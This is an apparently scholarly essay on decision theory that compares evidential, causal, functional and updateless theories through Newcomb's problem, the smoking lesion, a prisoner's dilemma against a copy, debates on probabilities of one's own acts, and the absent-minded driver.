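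Dominance arguments also assume that states are independent of acts. One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state, and given independence, it seems obvious that nobody should choose a dominated act. The student with an exam would rather not have studied, whatever her result, so not studying dominates studying when the states are "pass" and "fail". This is a bad argument for not studying, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

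### Two ways to sort the states

Whether either act dominates in Newcomb's problem depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We can sort them by what the predictor expected or, as with the transparent boxes, by whether the predictor is right:

| | Expected one box | Expected both | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
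| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each of the first two columns, but neither act dominates in the last two. Under Savage's rule, if the states are the predictor's expectations, taking both boxes has the higher expected value whatever fixed probabilities we give them. If the states are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, taking one box has the higher expected value, and the expected values are the same as under EDT.

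Jeffrey's desirability is the same under either division. For an act A and any partition into states S,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) notes that this formula holds for every partition for which the conditional probabilities exist. For taking both boxes, the terms are 0.01 × 1,001,000 and 0.99 × 1,000 under either division. Only their order changes, because "I take both and the predictor is right" is the same proposition as "I take both and the predictor expected me to".

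A restricted dominance principle follows from the formula. Suppose A is better than B in every state of some partition, and each state is exactly as probable given A as it is given B. Then A has the higher desirability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A)V(A and S) > Σ P(S | A)V(B and S) = Σ P(S | B)V(B and S) = V(B)

For example, suppose a bystander offers the agent $10 to pick up the opaque box with its left hand, and the predictor ignores which hand the agent uses. Using the left hand is better by $10 whatever the predictor predicted, and doesn't change the probability of either prediction, so a one-boxer should use it. An updateless agent can apply the same principle to policies, using its prior for the probabilities.

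Causal decision theorists instead restrict dominance to states that are causally independent of the act. They accept dominance when we sort by the predictor's expectation, which is causally independent of the choice, though not probabilistically independent. They object to sorting by the predictor's accuracy, which is probabilistically independent of the choice but depends on it causally. Once the predictor has written down "both", an agent that takes one box makes the prediction wrong. Each side therefore has a set of states that is independent in its own sense.

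### Gibbard's two conditions

The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out when a causal decision theorist can use Savage's theorem. Joyce reports two conditions, both of which concern what the agent believes would happen if it performed each act:

- Definiteness of outcome: for any act A, any state S and anything X that the agent cares about, the agent is certain, given S, either that A would bring X about or that A would not.
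- Instrumental act independence: for any act A and state S, the agent is certain that S would obtain if it did A if and only if S does in fact obtain.

When both conditions hold, every act's expected utility in Savage's theory equals its causal expected utility. They hold in Newcomb's problem if the state is the predictor's expectation and causation is understood in the ordinary way. An agent who knew that the predictor expected them to take both boxes would know what each choice would pay, and that neither choice would change the expectation.

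Now suppose that the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, with a fault that reverses the answer one night in a hundred, and that we read "if I took both boxes" as "if my program's output were 'both boxes'". If the program's output were different in the morning, the copy's output would have been different the night before, and the predictor's expectation would usually have been different too, so instrumental act independence fails. Definiteness also fails, because an agent that knows only that the predictor expected one box doesn't know whether the fault occurred. An output of "both boxes" would have led the predictor to leave the box empty if there was no fault, but to fill it if there was.

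Both conditions hold if the states are instead "fault" and "no fault". The program's output does not affect whether a fault occurs, and the two together determine the payoff.

| States | Prediction held fixed | Prediction follows the program |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor expected | Both conditions hold | Both conditions fail |
| Whether the fault occurred | Definiteness fails | Both conditions hold |

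The kind of supposition determines which states are suitable. Joyce thinks Gibbard's conditions are correct but that the foundation remains weak, because it keeps Savage's requirement that agents rank acts that have the same outcome in every state.

### Armendt's axioms

Armendt starts instead from Fishburn's 1973 theory, in which the agent ranks pairs of an act and an event. He treats both the act and the event as propositions, and takes the ranking to show how much the agent favours one proposition on the hypothesis that the other is true. This differs from favouring both being true. Someone may strongly favour having medical insurance on the hypothesis that she is seriously ill in hospital, but not favour being seriously ill in hospital on the hypothesis that she has insurance.

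His eleven axioms fall into three groups:

- Four describe what the agent ranks. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, and the ranking covers lotteries over them. Under each hypothesis except the contradiction, the agent has preferences over some of these lotteries, and it can compare all its preferences, including those under different hypotheses.
- Four describe how preferences combine. Fishburn's conditions of continuity, mixing and averaging apply here too. If a prospect has a place in the ranking under each of two exclusive hypotheses, it also has one under their disjunction. So by averaging, swimming on a holiday that may be sunny or cloudy ranks between swimming on a sunny one and swimming on a cloudy one.
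- Three require variety. The agent is not indifferent between everything, and Fishburn's reversal axiom and his condition on three exclusive events carry over to hypotheses.

The theorem then gives U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A on the hypothesis S), with the same P(S) for every act. To turn this into causal decision theory, Armendt has to say which states to use. Brian Skyrms had proposed full descriptions K of the factors that the agent believes are outside its influence and relevant to the results of its acts. With C standing for the possible consequences, the rule is

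U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | A and K) × U(A and K and C)

Critics objected that agents would need a subtle grasp of causation to find the right hypotheses K. Armendt answers that we can find them from the agent's preferences. For example, a smoker may believe that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Supposing that she smokes makes smoking look worse to her, because it suggests that she has the gene. But once she supposes that she has the gene, also supposing that she smokes doesn't change how smoking looks to her. In general, the hypotheses K are suitable if the agent is indifferent between A given K and A given K and A, and if the consequences are detailed enough to account for all the value of the act.

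He gives smoking a utility of 2 and cancer −1,000, and chooses probabilities that make smoking strong evidence for cancer. Under Jeffrey's formula, smoking is worth about −738 and refraining about −260. If she has the gene, smoking is worth about −843 and refraining about −845, and if she doesn't, they are worth about −153 and −155. Smoking is therefore better by about 2 whatever probability she gives to having the gene.

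Joyce doubts that this test captures causation, since the indifferences it requires aren't stated in terms of causes. He also rejects the reversal axiom, which implies that some act would be better if an asteroid destroyed all life in the next five minutes than if the world enjoyed a thousand years of peace and happiness. He can't think of such an act.

An updateless agent that takes one box breaks these axioms at a different point. Suppose a bet pays $1,000,000 if the opaque box is empty and nothing if it is full. Two lotteries on a fair coin both give the agent this bet on heads. On tails, one has the agent take only the opaque box and the other has it take both boxes. The one-boxing lottery is worth 500,000 whether the box is empty or full, and the two-boxing lottery is worth 500,500 either way, so by averaging the two-boxing lottery is better by 500. But an agent that values one-boxing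 at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000 must prefer the one-boxing lottery by 489,500, because the bet contributes the same amount to each lottery. Such an agent violates averaging, which in Armendt's system depends on the contents of the box having the same probability for all acts.

### Joyce's theorem for preferences under a supposition

Joyce's theorem lets the probabilities of states vary with the act. His agent has two rankings. One compares how likely propositions are under various suppositions ("X, supposing C, is at least as likely as Y, supposing D"), and the other compares how desirable they are. We can write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C, with a double bar because supposing need not be ordinary conditioning. A supposition function has to meet three conditions:

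- Coherence: for each C, the numbers P(X ‖ C) obey the laws of probability.
- Certainty: P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- Regularity: P(X ‖ C) is at least P(X and C).

Regularity means that supposing C never lowers the probability of possibilities in which C is already true. Ordinary conditioning satisfies this, because dividing P(X and C) by P(C) never makes it smaller.

These conditions allow a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The probability that the agent one-boxes and the box is full is then 0.495, and the probability that it one-boxes and the box is empty is 0.005. By regularity, the probability of a full box on the supposition of one-boxing must lie between 0.495 and 0.995. EDT uses 0.99 and CDT uses 0.5, both within this range.

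The theorem has seven axioms:

1. Supposing something the agent is already certain of changes neither ranking.
2. On the supposition that C, the agent is certain of C.
3. Under each supposition, the agent's preferences obey the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, its likelihood ranking obeys the usual laws of comparative probability, and the two fit together.
4. Likelihood comparisons across suppositions are complete and transitive, add up as probabilities do, and respect regularity, and they exclude infinitely small probabilities.
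5. Preferences across suppositions are complete and transitive and meet some technical conditions. A fully specified outcome is equally good whatever the agent supposes.
6. The levels of desirability available under different suppositions overlap, directly or through a chain of other suppositions.
7. Where preferences across suppositions reveal that one proposition is more likely than another, the likelihood ranking agrees.

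Joyce uses these to derive a unique supposition function P and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The value of an act A is Σ P(W ‖ A) × u(W), where the sum runs over fully specified outcomes W. Evidential decision theorists add a condition that turns P(W ‖ A) into ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theorists add whatever conditions describe causal beliefs. In his view, the two theories share an account of what makes a proposition valuable and differ in the beliefs from which they evaluate an act.

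None of the seven axioms requires states to be independent of acts. UDT 1.1 fits this framework with P(X ‖ π) as the prior probability of X given "π* = π", because conditioning meets all three requirements for supposition functions when every policy has positive probability. A theory that supposes a different program output in some non-evidential way can fit it too, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that they borrow Joyce's theorem for functional decision theory. Because the axioms are this general, they don't determine whether an agent should suppose that the prediction changes with its choice.

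### States as dependencies on the policy

Bradley (2006) argues in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* that the rules of Savage and Jeffrey are parts of one theory, because they apply to different kinds of prospect. The agent in his theory ranks conditionals as well as ordinary propositions, so each of Savage's acts becomes a series of conditionals, such as "if it rains, I have a wet stroll, and if it doesn't, I have a comfortable one".

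Besides completeness and transitivity, Bradley has four main axioms:

- Independence: the agent's preference between "if f, then α" and "if f, then β" does not depend on what would happen if f were false.
- Preference for conditionals: the agent prefers "if f, then α" to "if f, then β" exactly when it prefers "f and α" to "f and β".
- Averaging for disjunctions: f ranks between "f and g" and "f and not g".
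- Averaging for conditionals: a similar condition applies to "if f, then h or i, depending on whether g".

Further technical axioms supply propositions that behave like fair coins, which let us measure probabilities without assuming Bolker's impartiality. He also needs a strong condition of mitigation, on which any difference in desirability between two propositions can be offset by adding something to one of them. He thinks this only makes the proof easier. The result is a pair of rules:

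V(if X₁ then C₁, and if X₂ then C₂, and so on) = Σ P(Xᵢ) × V(Xᵢ and Cᵢ)

V(X) = Σ P(Yᵢ | X) × V(X and Yᵢ)

The first is Savage's rule, without his assumption that a consequence is equally good in every state. The second is Jeffrey's. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the million being there. "If the million is there, I get $1,001,000, and if it isn't, I get $1,000" is worth 501,000. "I take both boxes" is worth 11,000. An agent can consistently hold both valuations because the two prospects are different. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which prospect represents the act of taking both boxes.

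Bradley doesn't discuss predictors, but his framework suggests a way to make the two rules agree. We can let each state describe how the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy:

| How the box depends on the policy | Probability | Policy: one box | Policy: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full only for a one-boxing policy | 0.98 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full for either policy | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
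| Empty for either policy | 0.01 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only for a two-boxing policy | 0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

If the agent gives these states the same probabilities whichever policy it supposes, then P(S | π* = π) = P(S), and Savage's and Jeffrey's rules give the same values. One-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it does worse in the state with probability 0.98.

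These states have to describe dependence on the policy rather than the act. With transparent boxes, a predictor cannot reliably fill the box if and only if the agent goes on to take one box, because an agent could falsify every such prediction with the policy of taking one box only when the million is missing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that the dependence is circular, because the prediction depends on the act and the act depends on the prediction. The circle disappears if the prediction depends instead on the agent's policy, which is its rule for responding to what it sees.

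Under Savage's own theorem, the agent would still have to rank too many functions from states to payoffs. Four states and four possible payoffs give 256 functions, of which only two are policies. In Bradley's theory, a conditional whose two halves can't both be true counts as a contradiction, so the agent can leave out functions that pay the million when the box is empty.

Redefining the states in this way achieves less than it seems to, because some list of dependencies will reproduce any conditional probabilities. For the person who thinks cancer is 80% likely if they smoke and 20% likely if they don't, we could give "cancer only if I smoke" a probability of 0.6, "cancer either way" 0.2 and "no cancer either way" 0.2. This reproduces both conditional probabilities with states that are independent of the act. But someone who believes that a gene is responsible gives "cancer only if I smoke"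 a probability of zero. They think that whether they get cancer is already settled, and that smoking is only evidence about it. The new states restore independence without misrepresenting the agent's beliefs only if the agent thinks that the outcome depends on its policy.

### Functional decision theory and the six-way taxonomy

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to specify which correlations count as dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on the same function when both compute it. An agent following FDT supposes that its decision function has a particular output and works out what else would differ. If the output were different, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent would have made a different prediction. A gene doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so the agent holds the gene fixed.

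They support the distinction with an argument about commitments. An agent that follows CDT would bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction. But it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the commitment does nothing for its health. So even on causal grounds the two problems differ, although in both the agent acts too late to affect the large prize.

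*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* places FDT in a taxonomy that crosses updateful and updateless theories with three ways of supposing an act or a decision rule. Evidential theories condition on the act or rule. Causal theories intervene on it, which means that they set it from outside and change only what lies causally downstream. Functional theories also intervene, but in a graph whose arrows include logical dependence between computations. The six combinations give these recommendations:

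| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

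Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor examined the agent's decision rule, so the rule causally affects the prediction even though the act doesn't. Updatelessness alone changes CDT's verdict here, without any appeal to logic.

The formulas of Demski and colleagues belong in the updateless evidential row. Dai's theory is harder to place. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* counts it as functional, although Dai intended it to be evidential, because the theory seems to disagree with updateless EDT about smoking.

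### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT disagree in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the two choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction.

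The agent is certain that its copy cooperates, conditional on its own policy being to cooperate. Updateless EDT therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Under updateless CDT, the agent imagines changing the policy in its own head. Both policies come from the same source code, but changing one afterward wouldn't physically change the other. Defecting therefore pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000.

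Ignoring observations doesn't help an updateless agent here, because neither player has observed anything. But the causal verdict depends on which physical event we imagine changing. If we instead imagine changing the source code before anyone copied it, both policies change, and causal reasoning favours cooperation. A defender of updateless CDT could adopt this earlier standpoint, but would then need to explain how far back an agent should go, and would still have no answer for identical programs that different people wrote independently.

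Causal decision theorists reply that a cooperator gives up $1,000 whatever the copy does, and that some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such situations exist. For example, a predictor might pay only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and this would be no reason to choose that way in general. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this. It responds to what agents will do, not to how they decide, so any agent can win the million by being someone who will predictably take one box. The causal theorist can still insist that by the time of the choice, the agent can no longer bring this about.

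### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion is a sharper version of the smoking gene. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth 1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. EDT recommends refraining if the agent's probability of cancer is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given smoking than given refraining.

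Evidential decision theorists reply with the tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Ellery Eells. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, the agent can notice the urge before deciding. Once it knows about the urge, its decision provides no further evidence about the lesion.

For example, suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it feel the urge to smoke. Suppose also that most people smoke exactly when they feel this urge.

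| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, ignoring the urge | 207,000 | 794,000 |
| EDT, after noticing the urge | 207,000 | 206,000 |
| UDT, choosing a response to the urge | 500,500 | 500,000 |

If the agent ignores its urge to smoke, it estimates an 80% chance that it has the lesion if it smokes and a 20% chance if it refrains. If it takes the urge into account, the chance is 80% either way, so it might as well smoke and enjoy it.

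An updateless agent doesn't need the tickle defence, which seems to be unavailable to it because it doesn't condition on its urges. It considers the policy of smoking when it feels the urge, and on its prior this policy may tell it nothing about the lesion, even though the act of smoking does. The chance of cancer is then 50% under this policy and under the policy of abstaining. Smoking adds 1,000 in the half of cases in which the agent feels the urge, so the policy of smoking is better by 500. This argument works better than the claim that an updateless agent controls its own source code, because smoking and cancer are still correlated, and the urge, rather than the agent's policy, explains the correlation.

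The calculation fails if the lesion also affects how the agent responds to the urge, because the agent's policy is then evidence about the lesion. With these payoffs, updateless EDT recommends refraining if the policy of smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than 0.05 percentage points. Updateless CDT and FDT still recommend smoking, since intervening on the policy doesn't affect the lesion. This is the strongest case against the evidential version of UDT, because the agent gives up something it wants in exchange for good news about a fact that doesn't depend on the agent in any way.

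Defenders of updateless EDT can question whether the case makes sense. The statistics come from people who smoke when they feel like it, and it is unclear why the decision of an agent that reasons by updateless EDT should be correlated with the lesion in the same way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that updateless EDT seems to depart from FDT only on problems like this, which philosophers suspect are not well defined, and concludes that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The defenders' reply is weaker for an agent that cannot observe something that drives its choices, such as how much it likes smoking. Its decision could then give it evidence about itself that it had not already gained by feeling an urge.

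### Whether logical supposition is well defined

FDT recommends cooperating with the copy and smoking despite the lesion, which are the answers most of its supporters want. Its weakness is that nobody has a general account of what changes when we suppose that a program has a different output.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares what agents would have to find out under each theory. For EDT, we could record what similar agents did in the same situation and how well they fared. For CDT, we could assign acts to similar agents at random, as in a medical trial, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. For FDT, we would need to know how the world would be if every instance of a program behaved differently, and no one can yet say how to learn this from observation and experiment, even in principle.

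Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two working calculators, which must give the same answer to a sum even if their designs differ. The comparison is persuasive when two systems plainly compute the same function, but it helps less when they only resemble each other, or when we could describe one of them as computing several functions. Also, when we suppose that a program gives an output other than its actual one, we are supposing something provably false.

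Updateless EDT does not need a separate account of logical dependence, since the prior already contains the agent's beliefs about how its output correlates with everything else. But the agent acts on every correlation in that prior, however slight. Suppose the other prisoner is a different program by the same programmer, rather than a copy. With the payoffs above, updateless EDT cooperates if its own cooperation raises the probability that the other program cooperates by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Under FDT, the agent would first have to decide whether the two programs compute the same function, and FDT does not yet have a method for deciding this when they share only some of their code.

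## Probabilities of one's own acts, and randomised policies

An updateless agent's prior has to cover its own output as well as the outputs of other programs. Under the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, the agent needs this part of the prior to rank propositions such as "I do A or B", whose value is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by the agent's probabilities of doing each. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to do either values "I take one box or both" at 500,500. An agent that is 90% sure it will take one box values it at 892,100.

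Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts while it is deciding what to do. If they are right, "I do A or B" has no value, and the averaging axiom doesn't apply to an agent's options.

### The case against act probabilities

The 2026 draft *Prediction and Decision* describes a student who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts. They tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she predicts that she will go. Deciding to go would also give her a view of her future, but that view would be based on her reasons for walking and not on evidence that she will.

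Spohn turns this contrast into the principle that no adequate decision model may contain the agent's probabilities for its own acts. An act here is anything the model treats as completely under the agent's control. He argues that these probabilities would have no use. An agent compares how much it likes what would probably follow from each act, and the comparison doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to perform the act. So neither its preferences nor its choices could reveal the probability.

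He adds an argument about betting. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), illustrates it with an agent that prefers B to A by 4 units. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A, the net gain of 5 makes A the better act, so the agent should take the bet and do A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so if the agent's willingness to bet reflected a probability of doing A, the agent should treat them alike.

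Spohn's principle also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the act. If H is an act and S is an event that depends on it, then

P(H) = [P(S) − P(S | not H)] / [P(S | H) − P(S | not H)]

If an agent facing the 99% predictor assigns probability 0.598 to the million being in the box, the formula gives (0.598 − 0.01)/0.98 = 0.6 as its probability of taking one box. An agent that assigns no probability to its choice therefore cannot assign one to the contents of the box.

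In *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Levi gave a more elaborate argument, which Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates in reply to Rabinowicz. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can choose only among options that it regards as serious possibilities.
2. Suppose that it prefers *a* to *b*, and that its probability for each matches its fair betting rate, the highest price it would pay for a bet divided by the prize.
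3. Someone offers it a bet that pays a prize if it does *a*. It can now combine either act with taking or refusing the bet.
4. At any price below the prize, its best combination is to take the bet and do *a*. Its fair betting rate for *a* is therefore 1, so it is certain that it will do *a*.
5. By the first premise, *b* was never an option.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's only options are always its best ones, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

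Levi rejects this conclusion and blames the assumption that the agent has probabilities for its acts. He doesn't claim that having them is contradictory. He says an agent could keep them as a useless by-product, as long as it did not use them to calculate expected values.

### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Rabinowicz disputes the fourth step. He argues that an agent may be willing to take the bet and do *a* together without being willing to take the bet by itself. Similarly, he says, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Levi replies that this doubt does not arise in his own example, because the agent can choose the bet and the act as a single option. To consider the bet by itself, he says, the agent would have to stop deliberating about *a*.

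I think Levi wins this exchange, but the argument still depends on identifying probabilities with betting rates, and Rabinowicz gives a good reason not to. A bet on the agent's own act gives the agent a new reason to perform it, so offering the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. The probability is therefore hard to measure, but the agent may still have one.

He also describes an arrangement that could measure the agent's probability of doing A. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on A with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell. If the prize is 100 and its probability of doing A is 0.3, buying at price C is worth 30 − C and selling is worth C − 30. An agent that judges the agreement by its worst case accepts only a price of 30, which reveals the probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty would be rare.

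He also answers the charge that these probabilities are useless. If an agent had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, it still has that evidence when it starts to deliberate, and there is no obvious reason to discard it. The agent can use low probabilities to identify unattractive options that aren't worth much thought. Probabilities of one's own acts also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In the "Death in Damascus" problem, a man must choose between two cities and knows that Death is waiting in the one Death predicted he would choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better. As he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

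Joyce replied to Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, and he prevents it by not using the probability of any act to calculate an act's expected utility. But he thinks an agent must have beliefs about its decisions to understand itself as the cause of what it does. These beliefs are self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and this confidence is evidence that it will. For the same reason, a deliberating agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what it was likely to do.

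Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. Ramsey, whose theory Liu and Price use as their model, did not. Ramsey's theory measures an agent's beliefs by the gambles he accepts, and a gamble on whether he accepts a gamble merely adds a reward for accepting. The theory therefore has no place for probabilities of present acts, though we can easily extend it. Liu and Price imagine a digital assistant in the agent's pocket that estimates what he will do from his restaurant bookings and purchases. The assistant has probabilities for his acts even if he has none while he is deciding.

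Alan Hájek rejects the thesis more directly in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He rebuts arguments for it from agency, betting and decision theory, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes a version of the thesis on which it is irrational to take predictions of one's own act into account while deliberating. An agent could follow that rule and still have probabilities for its own acts.

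### What UDT would lose

UDT 1.1 could work without assigning probabilities to its policies. It needs E(u | π* = π) for each policy π, and the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which here is the probability of the policy. But we can treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's probabilities may have gaps as long as we could fill them in consistently. The prior can then specify how likely the million is under each policy without specifying how likely each policy is. Levi accepts theories of this kind.

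Bolker's theorem would no longer apply, because averaging and impartiality both concern disjunctions, and "my policy is π₁ or π₂" would have no value. The agent would also have to be careful with descriptions of a predictor's accuracy. Levi complains that the accuracy figure usually given in Newcomb's problem is the probability of a choice given the prediction, which is the wrong way round for calculating expected utility. Suppose that 99% of the predictor's predictions of each kind are correct. If the two predictions are equally likely, the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.99. If the predictor predicts one-boxing only once in a thousand cases, that probability falls to about 0.09. The calculation therefore needs an unconditional probability for the prediction, which together with the accuracy figures determines a probability for the choice. We avoided this difficulty earlier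 by specifying the predictor's accuracy for each choice the agent might make.

In the button problem, "I press green the second time" is true under two policies. UDT 1.0 averages over them, so it needs a probability that the first press was green. Levi's thesis allows this if the agent is deliberating only about the second press, because Levi lets agents predict the choices they make at other times. But if the agent is deliberating about the whole policy, it has no such probability, and "green the second time" has no value.

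Levi also denies that choosing a complete strategy at the start is equivalent to choosing separately at each stage. An agent at the first stage can predict its later choices but doesn't yet have them as options. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 disagree about the buttons for this reason, since UDT 1.0 treats the other press as something to predict, while UDT 1.1 treats both presses as part of one choice.

Spohn's claim that act probabilities are useless is therefore true of UDT 1.1 but false of UDT 1.0. UDT 1.1 makes the same choice whatever positive probabilities its prior gives to its policies. The Happy Dance problem shows how depending on these probabilities can go wrong: with the material conditional, planning to dance looks better the more likely the agent is to dance, which is the reasoning that Joyce rules out.

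Another reason to think the thesis does little damage to UDT is that Spohn and Levi are concerned with an agent in the middle of a decision, whereas an updateless agent's prior dates from before the decision began. If a designer supplied the prior, its probabilities for the agent's policies resemble the estimates of the digital assistant. They are the probabilities of someone predicting the agent, even though the agent stores them.

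### The absent-minded driver

The proposition "I follow π₁ or π₂" doesn't specify which policy the agent follows. "I toss a coin to decide what to do" describes a third policy, and the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms don't require its value to lie between those of π₁ and π₂.

The absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, shows how much these values can differ. A driver is going home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

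Both exits give him the same observation, so a policy without randomness must tell him to do the same thing at each. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by continuing with probability p at each exit, independently. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

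This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

| Proposition | Value |
|---|---|
| I always exit | 0 |
| I always continue | 1 |
| I always exit or I always continue, each equally likely | 1/2 |
| I toss a coin before leaving and do what it says at both exits | 1/2 |
| I toss a new coin at each exit | 5/4 |
| I continue with probability 2/3 at each exit | 4/3 |

The disjunction satisfies averaging, because its value is between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin before leaving happens to have the same value, though the driver would need to write down the result because he would forget it. Tossing a new coin at each exit is better than either pure policy because it lets him continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

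If we treat a randomised policy as a lottery between pure policies, this violates two axioms for lotteries. Betweenness requires a lottery between two options to rank between them, but the new-coin policy is worth 5/4, more than either option. Independence requires that mixing two policies with the same option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Always continuing is better than always exiting, but if we mix each of them half and half with continuing, the first is still worth 1 and the second becomes the new-coin policy, worth 5/4.

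The driver's preferences over payoffs are ordinary. If he tosses a new coin at each exit, he faces a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of 1, and he values this lottery at its expectation. The axioms fail for mixtures of policies because he carries out the same policy twice, so the chances of some outcomes depend on p squared. The mixing axioms of Fishburn and Armendt, which concern lotteries over acts, can therefore be relied on only when a single toss settles the whole policy in advance.

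Dai's agent is a deterministic program, so it gives the same output at both exits unless its inputs differ, and any randomness must come from those inputs. Suppose the agent rolls a die at each exit and observes the result. A policy then specifies the faces on which it continues, and UDT 1.1 can choose a policy that continues on exactly four of the six, for a value of 4/3.

UDT 1.0 may not manage this. Suppose its prior treats its responses to the six faces as independent, with an even chance of continuing on each. Its expected payoff is then about 1.21 conditional on continuing when it rolls a one, and about 1.04 conditional on exiting. The same is true for every face, so the agent continues on all six and gets 1. As with the buttons, each choice is sensible given what the agent expects of the others, but together they lose the benefit of randomising.

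### A predictor that punishes randomising

Randomising can also be worse than either pure policy. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the opaque box only if it foresees that the agent will take one box without randomising. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide finds the opaque box empty and gets either nothing or 1,000, so this policy is worth 500.

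Independence fails here as well. One-boxing is better than two-boxing, but a half-and-half mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing is worth 500, while mixing two-boxing with itself is still worth 1,000. The disjunction "I take one box or I take both, without randomising" is worth 500,500 if the two acts are equally likely. Tossing a coin gives the agent the same chance of taking each number of boxes, but it is worth only 500 because the predictor treats randomising differently.

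A predictor that instead learns the agent's probability r of taking one box, and fills the box with that same probability, does not have this effect. The policy is then worth 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r), which lies between the two pure values, as betweenness requires.

### Replacing conditioning with regression

UDT conditions on the output of the agent's algorithm, but if the algorithm randomises, we may know everything about it and still not know which output it will give. One answer is to condition on complete randomised policies, such as "I continue with probability 2/3". A 2016 proposal is instead to find a value for each action, using a linear regression in place of conditional expected utility.

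Let p be the list of probabilities with which the agent's program takes each action. Until the agent finishes reasoning, it doesn't know p, so its prior covers worlds with different values of p and correspondingly different utilities u. Only one value of p is correct, so some of these worlds are logically impossible, but the agent can't yet tell which.

The most obvious way to value an action a is the ratio E[u pₐ] / E[pₐ], which gives more weight to worlds where the program is more likely to take a. The proposal rejects this ratio because it gives an answer even when there is only one world and p is fixed. In that case the ratio conditions on the outcome of the program's own random choice, much as EDT would, and doesn't compare different ways the program might have behaved.

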